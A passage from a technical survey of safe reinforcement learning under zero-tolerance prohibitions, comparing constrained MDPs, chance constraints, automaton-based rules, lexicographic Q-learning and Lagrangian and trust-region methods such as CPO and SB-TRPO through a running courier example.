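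Sauté RL offers little at a budget of exactly zero. Before the first violation z is always 0, so the extra input gives the policy no information. The method then reduces to a loss of n at every step after a violation, much like the penalty of Thomas and coauthors in the previous section. The experimental version cannot be used at d = 0, because it divides each cost by d.

Tracking a running total of violations in the state doesn't make a constraint strict either. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) also track cumulative violation, but they use a bounded penalty where Sauté RL would ideally use an infinite one. They prove that the total excess over T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average excess shrinks towards zero, but the total may keep growing. Their constraint also lets careful steps offset earlier excesses, which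 a prohibition can't allow.

### When the right action depends on where the run began

Limits on expected cost have a different problem, which Moshe Haviv described in 1996. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyze his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. In the example, the expected share of time that a process spends in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. From its starting point x, the process has a 50% chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent can choose action a, which earns $10 per step, or action b, which earns $20 per step but leads the process to spend 10% of its time in bad states.

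For a run that starts at x, choosing b would give an expected share of

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

This is above 0.125, so the agent has to choose a. If the run starts at y, action b gives 0.1, which is within the limit, so the agent should choose b. The best action at y therefore depends on where the run began. This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, that a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. Value-based methods rely on that principle, which is one reason Q-learning with a safety threshold can fail, as the next section explains.

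Chong and coauthors reply that the limit at y drops from 0.125 to 0.05. The unlucky branch uses up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the original 0.125, which leaves 0.025. Because the process reaches y only half the time, it may spend 0.025/0.5 = 0.05 of its time in bad states from there. They call this adjusted limit the "residual" constraint and prove that the original policy is optimal at y under it.

The reply saves the principle, but Chong and coauthors concede that it may not satisfy Haviv. In another example, a person must keep the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3 and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is 1%, their formula sets the residual limit after a win at 10.2, or 1,020% of the time. No one can exceed that limit, so the winner can do anything, and the best policy squanders the money. The limit is so high because losing, the likely outcome, leaves a little of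 the allowance unused. The formula transfers all of this unused allowance to the rare case of winning, where it raises the limit a hundred times as much.

Haviv favored applying the limit to every run instead of the average. No policy in his example would then be permitted, because half the runs enter the region with 20% bad states. Chong and coauthors suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. The limit of 0.125 would then apply to what follows actions a and b but not to the unlucky branch, and the agent would choose b at y wherever it started. That seems sensible for risks outside the agent's control, but it drops the original limit on the whole process.

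### Why a limit of exactly zero needs no memory

Both problems disappear when the limit is zero and the rule concerns only the current state and action. Suppose the expected total cost from the start must be zero, and the agent has a positive probability of reaching some state y. Costs are never negative, so the expected total is at least the probability of reaching y times the expected cost from y onwards, which must therefore also be zero. The same limit applies at every state the agent can reach, so the agent has no used allowance to remember or unused allowance to pass on.

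It follows that the best permitted policy can be stationary:

1. Find the feasible set, the states from which some policy avoids violation forever.
2. In each of these states, remove every action that could cause a violation or lead outside the feasible set.
3. A policy, with or without memory, has a violation probability of zero exactly when it uses only the remaining actions.
4. What remains is an ordinary MDP without a constraint, so one of its best policies is stationary and deterministic.

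*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) expresses the first two steps with a function of the state and action. Its value is 0 if some policy can avoid all damage after that action, and minus infinity otherwise. The agent can look this value up without memory and learn it separately from the reward. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for systems that switch between an experimental aircraft controller and a trusted backup. The best safe switching policy depends only on the current state, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find it with a suitably modified reward.

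The result covers prohibitions but not duties. Suppose the courier earns one point for every minute it waits at the depot, but must deliver its parcel eventually. Waiting another minute is always better, but waiting forever breaks the rule, so there is no best policy. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller et al., 2024) proves that agents can get as close as desired to the highest reward in such cases. The courier could count a large number of minutes and then leave. A stationary policy could achieve much the same by leaving with a small probability each minute.

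### How a small tolerance brings the problem back

Sometimes no policy can reach zero risk, so the designer allows a small tolerance. Suppose the courier's day starts with roadworks, where it has an unavoidable 0.001 risk of hitting someone. It then makes one trip, either by the fast route, with a risk of 0.01, or by the safe route, with no risk. The designer sets a chance constraint of δ = 0.001 for the day, the lowest that any policy can meet.

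If nothing goes wrong at the roadworks, the courier has to take the safe route. If it hits someone there, the day already counts as a violation, and a second accident can't raise the probability of having at least one accident, so the best policy then takes the fast route for its two extra points.

Strict priority has the same flaw if it ranks policies by the probability of a run without violations. After the first violation, that probability is zero whatever the policy does, so actions differ only in reward. Limiting the expected number of violations avoids this, because a second violation still adds to the count, but it brings back Haviv's problem. If the limit is 0.001 expected violations, a courier that starts at the roadworks must always take the safe route after them, while one that starts beyond them may take the fast route one time in ten.

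Researchers who work on chance constraints handle the first problem with a single bit of memory. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) defines this bit as 1 until the system reaches an unsafe state and 0 from then on. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves that a random choice between two deterministic policies that use this bit can be optimal. It also concludes that such policies can be "controversial" for many applications, and the courier's behavior after an accident shows why. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that over an infinite horizon, the best policy may also change over time when discounting applies to the objective but not to the constraint.

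Making the tolerance smaller doesn't remove the need for memory. Even if δ and the unavoidable risk were both one in a billion, the courier would still behave differently after an accident. The bit becomes useless only when δ is exactly zero, because then it never changes in a permitted run.

### Rules that refer to the past

Some prohibitions, such as "never disclose X after being told that it is secret", need memory even at zero tolerance because they depend on earlier events. The agent may answer a question about X before it is told this but not afterward, even if the same person asks the same question both times.

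If the designer knows the rule, a finite automaton can supply the memory. This is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them when certain events occur:

| Current state | Someone tells the agent that X is secret | The agent discloses X |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Moves to Secret | Stays in Open |
| Secret | Stays in Secret | Moves to Violated |
| Violated | Stays in Violated | Stays in Violated |

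The designer pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. In the enlarged MDP, the rule is never to enter Violated, which concerns only the current state. The argument for a limit of zero therefore applies again, and a stationary policy on the pairs is enough. The agent has to store only which of its three states the automaton is in, not the whole conversation.

Zeitler and coauthors use this construction for ω-regular rules, a broad class that finite automata can check on endless runs. In one experiment, two simulated aircraft had to take turns entering a target region while keeping their distance from each other and from a leader. The environment recorded which aircraft had already entered. A standard policy-gradient method with a modified reward satisfied the rules in all test episodes, while Constrained Policy Optimization did so in 12%. These figures are for the most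 successful policy from each method's training, so a typical policy may do worse.

The enlarged MDP can grow quickly. Twenty secrets that can each be open or closed give about a million combinations, which is usually too many for a table, though a neural network needs only twenty extra inputs. Recognizing the events is a harder problem, because the automaton works only if some component can tell that a message declares X secret or that a paraphrase discloses it. A designer who can't detect these events reliably could adopt the stricter rule "never disclose X". That rule needs no memory of what people have said, but it also forbids disclosures that would have been harmless.

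When nobody can write the rule down, the agent may have to learn it from examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) train a recurrent neural network on runs labeled safe or unsafe. The network processes each run step by step and keeps a summary of the steps so far, which the policy receives along with the current state. In one task, a simulated robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold that the learner was not given.

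The network classified about 97% to 99% of runs correctly after training on roughly 400,000 of them per task. Policies that received the summary followed the hidden rules better than policies without it in three of the seven main tasks. The policies without it still did fairly well in almost all tasks, perhaps because the current state often contains some information about what came before. These experiments aimed for 90% of runs to comply, which is far from zero tolerance. A 100% target would require the network to assign a probability of exactly 1 to safety at every step, but training only pushes that probability close to 1. A classifier that mislabels one run in a hundred also can't confirm that violations never happen. The network also needed examples of runs that broke the rule to learn it.

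## Value-based methods that put safety strictly first

Removing every unsafe action in advance requires knowing how the environment works. An agent without that knowledge has to learn both which actions are safe and which are rewarding as it goes. Researchers adapt Q-learning to this task by giving each action two values, Q₁ for safety and Q₂ for reward. They keep the two separate because a single number cannot always represent the strict priority of safety over reward.

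### Two values for every action

Let Q₁(s, a) be minus the probability that a violation ever occurs if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It is 0 for a safe action and −1 for one that makes a violation certain. The agent then chooses in two steps:

1. Keep only the actions with the highest Q₁.
2. Among those, take the one with the highest Q₂.

The agent must also apply this filter when it updates Q₂. Ordinary Q-learning adds the value of the best next action to the reward, but here the maximum covers only the next actions that pass step 1. Suppose the courier can follow the street to the customer for 8 points, or go to the yard gate. From the gate it can cross the yard for 10 points with some risk, or walk around for 4 points with no risk. Going to the gate is safe, because the courier can still walk around. With an ordinary maximum, the gate would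 look worth 10, so the courier would go there, refuse to cross and end up with 4. The filter lowers the gate's value to 4, so the courier takes the street.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues study this rule for any number of ranked objectives in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The rule goes back to a 1998 algorithm by Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári.

### Why strict priority keeps the Bellman equation

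For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always picks lexicographically best actions. At least one such policy is stationary and deterministic, as in an ordinary MDP. Constrained MDPs lack this property, as Haviv's example showed. Shakerinava and colleagues explain the difference using the axioms of rational choice, since strict priority violates only continuity, while constrained MDPs also violate independence.

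The proof handles one objective at a time. Deleting every action whose Q₁ is below the maximum leaves a smaller MDP in which all policies are equally safe. These policies differ only in reward, so the ordinary theory applies.

This argument has a gap because the theorem, as stated, does not cover the case for which the paper introduces its Safety First axiom. The theorem assumes that each component of value has its own discount factor (a diagonal entry of a matrix) below 1, but the paper derives a factor of exactly 1 for safety. A run that ends in a violation must be worth −1 in the safety component no matter how many safe steps came first, and a smaller factor would bring that value closer to 0 with each step.

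The gap is easy to close for a prohibition. Let m(s) be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from state s, with m = 1 once a violation has occurred. If the agent always picks actions that attain this minimum, the average of m over all runs stays the same from step to step. The probability of a violation by step n can't exceed that average, because m is 1 in runs with a violation and at least 0 in the others. The violation probability therefore never exceeds the starting value of m, so the agent achieves the minimum without discounting safety. The rest of the proof works as long as the reward is discounted.

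The assumption does matter for duties. If the first priority is to reach a goal and there is no discounting, waiting is worth as much as setting off, because the agent can always set off later. An agent that chooses arbitrarily among the highest-valued actions may therefore wait forever.

Discounting safety just to satisfy the theorem would distort how the agent compares risks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 2% risk 100 steps ahead counts as 0.7%, so the agent would prefer it to an immediate risk of 1%. This distortion does no harm when a risk-free action is available.

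The model also ends the run at the first violation, so the courier cannot become careless after an accident. A stationary policy is therefore enough even when some risk is unavoidable.

### Why a threshold breaks it

Designers often relax strict priority by treating all risks up to a threshold θ as equally acceptable. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows with a very small example that the Bellman equation can fail under this thresholded priority.

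Four states lie in a row: a forbidden state, A, B and a goal. In A, the agent chooses to go left, towards the forbidden state, or right, towards B. It moves as intended with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise. From B it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to A. The agent loses a point with every move, so shorter episodes score higher, which favors going left. The threshold of 0.85 would be unacceptable in practice, but it makes the effect easy to see.

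| What the agent currently does in A | Risk if it goes left now | Risk if it goes right now | Its new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left, which is allowed and quicker |
| Goes left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Right, the only action allowed |

The agent can go left once without breaking the safety requirement, but not on every visit. Under either policy, the estimates favor the other one, so the agent keeps switching and learning never converges.

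This can't happen with exact values and a threshold of zero if a safe policy exists. If the current policy is safe from some state, an action with zero risk leads only to states from which that policy is still safe. The agent can therefore switch to such actions in any number of states without creating a risk.

For positive thresholds, Lee and colleagues propose recursive constraints, which allow an action only if it has passed the test under every policy so far. In the example, the agent tries going left, finds a risk of 0.89 and rules that action out for good. But early estimates are often little better than random, so a single bad one can permanently exclude a good action. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), by the same researchers, describes a remedy. The agent computes the risk over one step, then two, and so on, deliberately overestimating it, and allows an action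 only if the largest figure so far is within the threshold. This makes the method cautious. The researchers also propose a less cautious heuristic, which delays switching between policies and converges in this example.

### A maze that thresholds cannot solve

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, examine the thresholded version of the 1998 algorithm. It cuts off the value of the first objective at a threshold τ:

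Q₁(s, a) = min( τ, E[ r₁ + γ · max Q₁(s′, a′) ] )

All actions that reach τ are tied, and the agent chooses between them by the second objective.

In their maze, the goal is two squares above the start, with a penalty tile in between. The direct path takes two moves and crosses the tile, while a detour of four moves avoids it. The first objective is to reach the goal, which earns a reward on arrival, and the second is to avoid penalty tiles. The agent should obviously take the detour, but no single threshold makes it do so reliably. Suppose that the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9:

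- With τ = 1, only the final move into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the agent follows the highest Q₁, which means the shortest path, and it ignores the penalty.
- The first move of the detour is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. Lowering τ to 0.729 allows it, but on the square next to the goal, bumping into the wall is worth 0.9 and is now good enough too. The agent has no reason to take the last step.
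- Without discounting, every action is worth 1, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. It therefore has no reason to go there at all.

Treating all actions within a slack δ of the best one as tied also fails. The slack has to be at least γ(1 − γ²) to allow the detour at the start, but below 1 − γ to make the agent enter the goal at the end. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, and typical values are close to 1. At γ = 0.99, for example, δ would have to be at least 0.0197 and also below 0.01. Tercan and Prabhu also tried learning from the actions the agent actually takes instead of the best available ones, but the policy kept oscillating.

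The maze puts a duty first, reaching the goal, so it is weaker evidence against giving prohibitions strict priority than it may seem. If avoiding the tile comes first and reaching the goal second, strict priority solves the maze. Every move of the detour has a safety value of exactly 0, so the discounted reward then leads the agent to take the shortest safe path.

Thresholded Q-learning can fail to enforce a limit on accumulated harm. Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that it fails when the first objective gives rewards before the episode ends, because the algorithm ignores the rewards the agent has already received. Including the remaining harm budget in the state would supply that information.

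### Following gradients in order of priority

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative does not use an optimal value function. At each update, their algorithm computes a gradient for every objective and selects the most important objective that is still below its threshold. It then rotates the selected objective's gradient until its angle with the gradient of every more important objective is below 90 degrees by a chosen margin. A small step in the new direction improves the selected objective without making the more important ones worse. If no such direction exists, the algorithm stops.

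They tested it on two maze tasks, with ten training runs each. When avoiding penalty tiles came first and speed second, 7 of the 10 runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal came first, 4 of the 10 did. This is progress, since thresholded Q-learning fails on both tasks. But even a successful run can miss an objective in one episode out of ten, and a prohibition would need far more reliable training.

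Skalse and colleagues also have a policy-gradient version, which learns multipliers to enforce constraints that keep the more important objectives from getting worse. These constraints need a small tolerance so that some policy satisfies them with room to spare, and the method shrinks this tolerance during training.

### Ties that estimates rarely reach

Under strict priority, reward matters only when two actions are exactly equally safe, but learned safety values are almost never exactly equal. Suppose the courier has two risk-free routes, one worth 8 points and the other 5. The true Q₁ is 0 for both. If a neural network estimates −0.0002 for the first and −0.0001 for the second, the courier always takes the route worth 5 because of noise in its safety estimates, and the difference in reward has no effect.

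A table of values can avoid this. If every Q₁ entry starts at exactly 0 and only violations are penalized, the entries for safe actions never change, so they remain tied. But a dangerous action that hasn't yet caused a violation also has an entry of 0. If the entries start at random values, those for safe actions approach 0 without reaching it. In a neural network, ties are even less likely, because an update for one action also shifts the estimates for others.

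The usual remedy is a slack τ, so that actions within τ of the safest one count as tied. This turns the prohibition into a soft one. If the fast route carries a risk of 0.001 and τ is 0.002, the courier treats both routes as equally safe and takes the fast one for its 2 extra points. The excess can also build up over a run. Skalse and coauthors prove that, in the long run, the agent's safety score is at most

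τ/(1 − γ)

below the best achievable, and that some environments reach this bound. For a discounted count of violations with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, the excess can be as large as 0.1 violations per run.

They also prove that the algorithm converges to a strictly optimal policy if five conditions hold:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
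4. The learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, which also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.
5. The slack is positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions in the same state, for every objective.

The fourth condition also covers forbidden actions, so the theorem guarantees safety only for the finished policy, as the paper states. Taken literally, the fifth condition cannot hold when two actions are equally safe, because their difference is zero and a positive slack cannot be smaller than that. The paper discusses tied actions elsewhere, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference. Under that reading, the slack separates true ties from small differences in risk once the estimates are accurate enough.

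For the courier, the smallest nonzero difference in safety is p, the risk on the fast route, so the designer needs to know roughly how small p might be, as when choosing a penalty. Skalse and coauthors concede that one can't generally determine the limit on the slack in advance.

They suggest shrinking the slack to zero very slowly during training, so that it eventually falls below p, whatever p is. But if the slack shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates, the agent may permanently discard an action that is truly tied for safest. They expect a slow enough schedule to work in practice but have not proved that it converges. Another option is to use the two-valued safety function of Castellano and coauthors as Q₁. Safe actions then tie exactly, so no slack is needed, but the agent still has to learn which actions are safe.

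Skalse and coauthors tested their algorithms on three simulated tasks, with mixed results. In a pole-balancing task with a safe region for the cart, the version based on Q-learning earned the most reward among the safer methods. In a grid world where a random move occurred 10% of the time, the same version was the safest method but earned no reward. The lack of reward may result from the problem of ties, or strict priority may be working as intended, since random moves make many paths to the goal slightly risky.

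The third task was to drive a car through a busy intersection, and every algorithm had about as many collisions as a random agent. The lexicographic algorithms still learned to reach their destination more often. The paper describes this as failing gracefully, because the agent at least improves on its second objective. This is a bad way to fail when the first objective is a prohibition, because an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions should stop driving rather than pursue its reward.

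### Safety first with recorded data

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. It first trains a policy to minimize cost, then continues training the same network to maximize reward. The second phase could undo the first, so it includes a learned multiplier that penalizes cost above a budget κ. The priority on safety therefore has a threshold, and every policy whose expected cost is at most κ counts as safe.

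The paper proves that, with high probability, the policy from the first phase has an expected cost of at most κ plus an error term. The error term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many records. It never reaches zero, even if κ is zero. The data must also cover the situations that the learned policy will meet, which the paper acknowledges may be hard to check in practice. The bound applies to the policy before the reward phase changes it.

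In a driving simulator where avoiding crashes came first, avoiding speeding second and reward last, training in phases brought crashes within their limit, then speeding, and then raised the reward while keeping both within their limits. When the experimenters swapped the priorities of crashes and speeding, the order of improvement changed to match. A baseline trained on a single weighted reward did not become comparably safe at any of the crash weights they tried, from 10 to 5,000.

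*LexiSafe* stayed within its safety cost budget on all twelve robot tasks and had the highest average reward of the six methods compared. Its average cost was 65% of the budget on one group of tasks and 50% on the other. FISOR, a method with hard constraints, used only 14% and 1% but earned much less reward. Both methods count as safe on the benchmark, so *LexiSafe* ranks higher for its reward. Under strict safety priority, FISOR's policies would rank higher on average because their cost is lower.

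## Gradient methods with the violation limit set to zero

Gradient methods avoid the problem of ties because they don't need to check whether two actions are equally safe. They treat the prohibition as a constrained MDP with the violation limit d set to 0, so in principle a designer could use any standard constrained algorithm and change only the value of d.

In practice, a limit of zero causes problems for both main types of gradient method: Lagrangian methods, which learn how heavily to penalize violations, and trust-region methods, which check each small policy change against the limit.

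### Learning the price of a violation

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with a single score:

J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost, and the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the policy to raise the score at the current λ.
2. Change λ to max(0, λ + α · (C(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

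With a positive limit, the multiplier λ can rise or fall. For the courier with p = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the courier always takes the fast route when λ is below 200, so λ rises, and never takes it when λ is above 200, so λ falls. The courier can alternate between these two policies forever, with only the average close to the permitted one fast trip in ten.

At d = 0, the multiplier can only rise, because C(π) is never negative. This stops the swings, but Wagner and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A low starting value can permit violations, and a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

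The step size α matters too. With p = 0.001, the courier needs a multiplier λ of 2,000 to stay out of the yard. If λ starts at 0 and the agent updates it after every trip with α = 1, each violation adds 1, so the courier commits about 2,000 violations over some 2 million trips before λ is large enough. With α = 10,000, one violation is enough, but λ is five times as large as necessary and never comes down.

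In theory, an oversized multiplier doesn't change the best policy here, but it can do harm during training. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 in two tasks with a simple simulated robot, the robot kept to its cost limit but earned substantially less reward. That limit was positive, so the multiplier could at least come down later.

A multiplier that never falls also has an advantage. In another of their tasks, a four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. Running needed a higher multiplier than the algorithm had reached, and violations rose sharply. Achiam and coauthors warn that this can happen after a multiplier has come down, and at d = 0 the multiplier cannot come down.

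### Why no policy has room to spare

Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods usually assume strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition. It requires a policy π̄ whose expected cost is below the limit by some positive amount ξ, the slack:

C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this assumption mild in practice, because designers usually know of a cautious policy that satisfies it. That is reasonable for positive limits. At d = 0.001, for example, the courier's safe route has a slack of 0.001. But at d = 0, the assumption requires a policy with a negative expected cost, which is impossible. A courier that never leaves the depot has an expected cost of zero, so it meets the limit with no slack.

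The slack matters because it limits how large the multiplier has to be. If J* is the reward of the best permitted policy, the optimal multiplier λ* satisfies

λ* ≤ (J* − J(π̄)) / ξ

The proof by Ding and coauthors is short:

1. At λ*, the highest score that any policy can reach is exactly J*.
2. The cautious policy π̄ therefore scores at most J*. Its score is at least J(π̄) + λ*ξ, because it stays below the limit by at least ξ.
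3. So J(π̄) + λ*ξ ≤ J*, and rearranging gives the bound.

J* isn't known in advance, so algorithms use the largest possible reward gap instead. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) uses episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so its bound is H/ξ. The courier's reward is at most 10, so the corresponding bound is 10/d.

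This bound goes to infinity as d goes to zero, but the multiplier may stay finite. The table compares the bound with the multiplier the courier needs in two versions of the problem. In the first, the courier chooses between two routes with p = 0.001. In the second, which appeared earlier, it chooses a speed v and earns 2v extra points at a risk of v².

| Limit d | Bound, 10/d | Multiplier for two routes | Multiplier for a choice of speed |
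|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 10 million | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 1 billion | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0 | None | 2,000 or more | No finite value |

With two routes, the reward gap shrinks in proportion to the slack. A limit of d lets the courier take the fast route on a share d/p of its trips, which earns 2d/p extra points on average. Dividing by the slack, d, gives 2/p at every limit. With a choice of speed, the best permitted speed is √d, which earns 2√d extra points. This gain shrinks more slowly than d, so the multiplier grows in proportion to 1/√d.

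As in the two-route case, every finite MDP with a violation-free policy has a finite optimal multiplier. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so finding the best policy is a linear program, and linear programs have finite optimal multipliers even without strict feasibility. This is consistent with the earlier result that a large enough penalty works in a known finite environment.

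Setting d = 0 removes the advance guarantee. Many proofs confine the multiplier to an interval whose length is set by the slack, and their error bounds grow with that length. When Ding and Lavaei assume a slack of ξ, their bounds on lost reward and on violations both contain the factor 1/ξ, so they give no information when ξ is zero. A Lagrangian method may still find a safe policy, as it does for the courier with two routes, but these theorems can't be used to predict how long that will take. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that zero violation cannot be ensured in its setting without Slater's condition.

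### Safety margins that need slack

Some Lagrangian methods come with a proof of zero violation. They optimize against a stricter limit than the real one, so that learning errors use up the margin without breaking the real limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses this method and assumes a stronger version of Slater's condition.

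*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) has one of the strongest results of this kind. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, starts with a wide margin and narrows it in proportion to t^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor, where t is the number of episodes so far. After a million episodes, the margin is still about a tenth of its original width. The algorithm also adds two terms to the score, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that keeps the multiplier from swinging.

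Zuo and coauthors measure violation by adding up the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit in expectation, without letting cautious episodes offset the others. Over T episodes, this total grows only with powers of log T. Earlier methods that also guaranteed convergence of the final policy had bounds of about T^(6/7) or worse. The tradeoff is that lost reward may grow as fast as T^(5/6). They also prove that, with suitable fixed settings, the current policy eventually stops exceeding the limit.

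None of this carries over to a limit of zero. With a margin of ε, the algorithm would target an expected cost of −ε, which is impossible. The main analysis starts only once the margin is at most half the slack, and it assumes the largest possible violation in every earlier episode. Even with plenty of slack, the paper's estimate of the number of these earlier episodes grows at least with the ninth power of the episode length. The resulting bound on total violation is constant in T but may be enormous.

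The experiments used small random environments with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. FlexDOME's cumulative violation stayed almost flat, while two other Lagrangian methods kept accumulating violations. However, Zuo and coauthors had to multiply the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because the full margin made the algorithm too conservative. The results show that a shrinking margin can work well, but they hardly test the theorem's margin.

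### How trust-region methods keep to a limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and coauthors, doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost, along with the directions that would change its reward and its cost the fastest.
2. Among policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d.
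3. If no nearby policy is predicted to meet the limit, take a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as possible and ignores the reward.
4. Shorten the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

The nearby policies form the trust region. CPO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and keeps its average over states below a bound δ. The bound limits the errors in the predictions, which are accurate only close to the current policy.

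Some error always remains. In theory, if step 2 succeeds, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy and then returning to the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. An ε of 0.001 is then enough to allow 1.4 expected violations per run, even with d set to 0.

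### How CPO can become safe and useless

Wagner and coauthors use a small example to show a different problem at d = 0. In courier terms, suppose the agent can stay at the depot and earn nothing, or enter the yard and earn a point. In the yard, it can walk safely or run, which causes a violation. The best policy is to enter and walk.

Let x be the probability that the courier enters and y the probability that it runs once inside. The expected cost is xy, so the courier can lower it by running less or by entering less. A recovery step does both, since it ignores the reward the courier loses by staying at the depot. Recovery steps never make the courier enter more often, so its reward can never exceed the initial value of x.

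Suppose the courier starts by choosing at random in both places. With very small steps and no discounting, y falls towards 0 while x falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The policy ends up almost perfectly safe, with a third of the reward it could have earned.

In this example, every update is a recovery step because step 2 always fails. The KL divergence that Wagner and coauthors use becomes infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the current policy sometimes takes, so no policy in the trust region has a cost of exactly zero.

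The argument depends on the order of the two policies in the divergence, which is not symmetric. Achiam and coauthors use the opposite order, which allows an exact update to drop an action once it has become rare. The courier could stop running altogether and then enter the yard any number of times. The example therefore proves that one idealized version of CPO gets stuck. Whether the practical algorithm also gets stuck is an empirical question.

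### Requiring only part of the possible improvement

To avoid this trap, Wagner and coauthors propose safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO). At each update, it finds the lowest cost cₖ that any policy in the trust region can achieve. It then chooses the policy in the trust region with the highest reward that satisfies

C(π) ≤ C(πₖ) − β · (C(πₖ) − cₖ)

Here πₖ is the current policy, and β is a number between 0 and 1 called the safety bias. If the current cost is 0.10 and the lowest cost within reach is 0.06, a β of 0.75 requires a cost of at most 0.07. At least one policy always meets this condition, so the algorithm never needs a separate recovery step.

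With β = 1, the rule reduces to CPO with a limit of zero. A smaller β leaves some freedom to pursue reward. In the yard, the courier can make most of the required reduction by running less and use the remaining freedom to enter more often.

For finite MDPs, Wagner and coauthors prove that the expected cost converges to the lowest any policy can achieve, whatever the initial policy. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest value among policies with that lowest cost. The proof relies on the cost never rising from one update to the next, and requires neither slack nor a bound on a multiplier. If the cost settled above the minimum, mixing a little of a safer policy into the current one would give a nearby policy with a lower cost, and the update would have had to achieve some of that reduction.

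In the limit, the algorithm thus puts safety, measured by expected discounted cost, strictly first. If no policy is free of violations, the algorithm approaches the policy with the lowest cost instead of failing.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop. If the initial policy gives every action some probability, every later policy does too, because dropping an action would make the divergence infinite. The cost may therefore approach zero without reaching it after any finite number of updates. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, which is impossible for a neural network.

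The practical version computes two steps within the trust region, one that raises the reward fastest and one that lowers the cost fastest, and mixes them. Suppose the reward step is predicted to raise the cost by 1 and the cost step to lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so the cost step must make up five-sixths of the mixture. Wagner and coauthors prove that a small enough mixed step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient isn't zero. It also doesn't reduce the reward if the cost step doesn't point against the reward gradient. Both results assume exact gradients, while the algorithm estimates them from samples.

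### Results with every limit set to zero

Unusually, Wagner and coauthors also ran all ten competing algorithms with a cost limit of 0. They used seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Five are set to the hardest difficulty level and require a robot to circle, push an object or reach goals while avoiding hazards. In the other two, a walking or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds, and SB-TRPO used β = 0.75 throughout.

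They report the share of episodes without any violation and the "safe reward", an average in which every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives both for SB-TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, a trust-region method with a learned multiplier:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99% safe) | 0.96 (99%) | 11 (81%) |
| Point Push | 0.33 (79%) | −1.2 (77%) | −0.49 (78%) |
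| Car Push | 0.38 (71%) | −1.3 (93%) | −0.19 (89%) |
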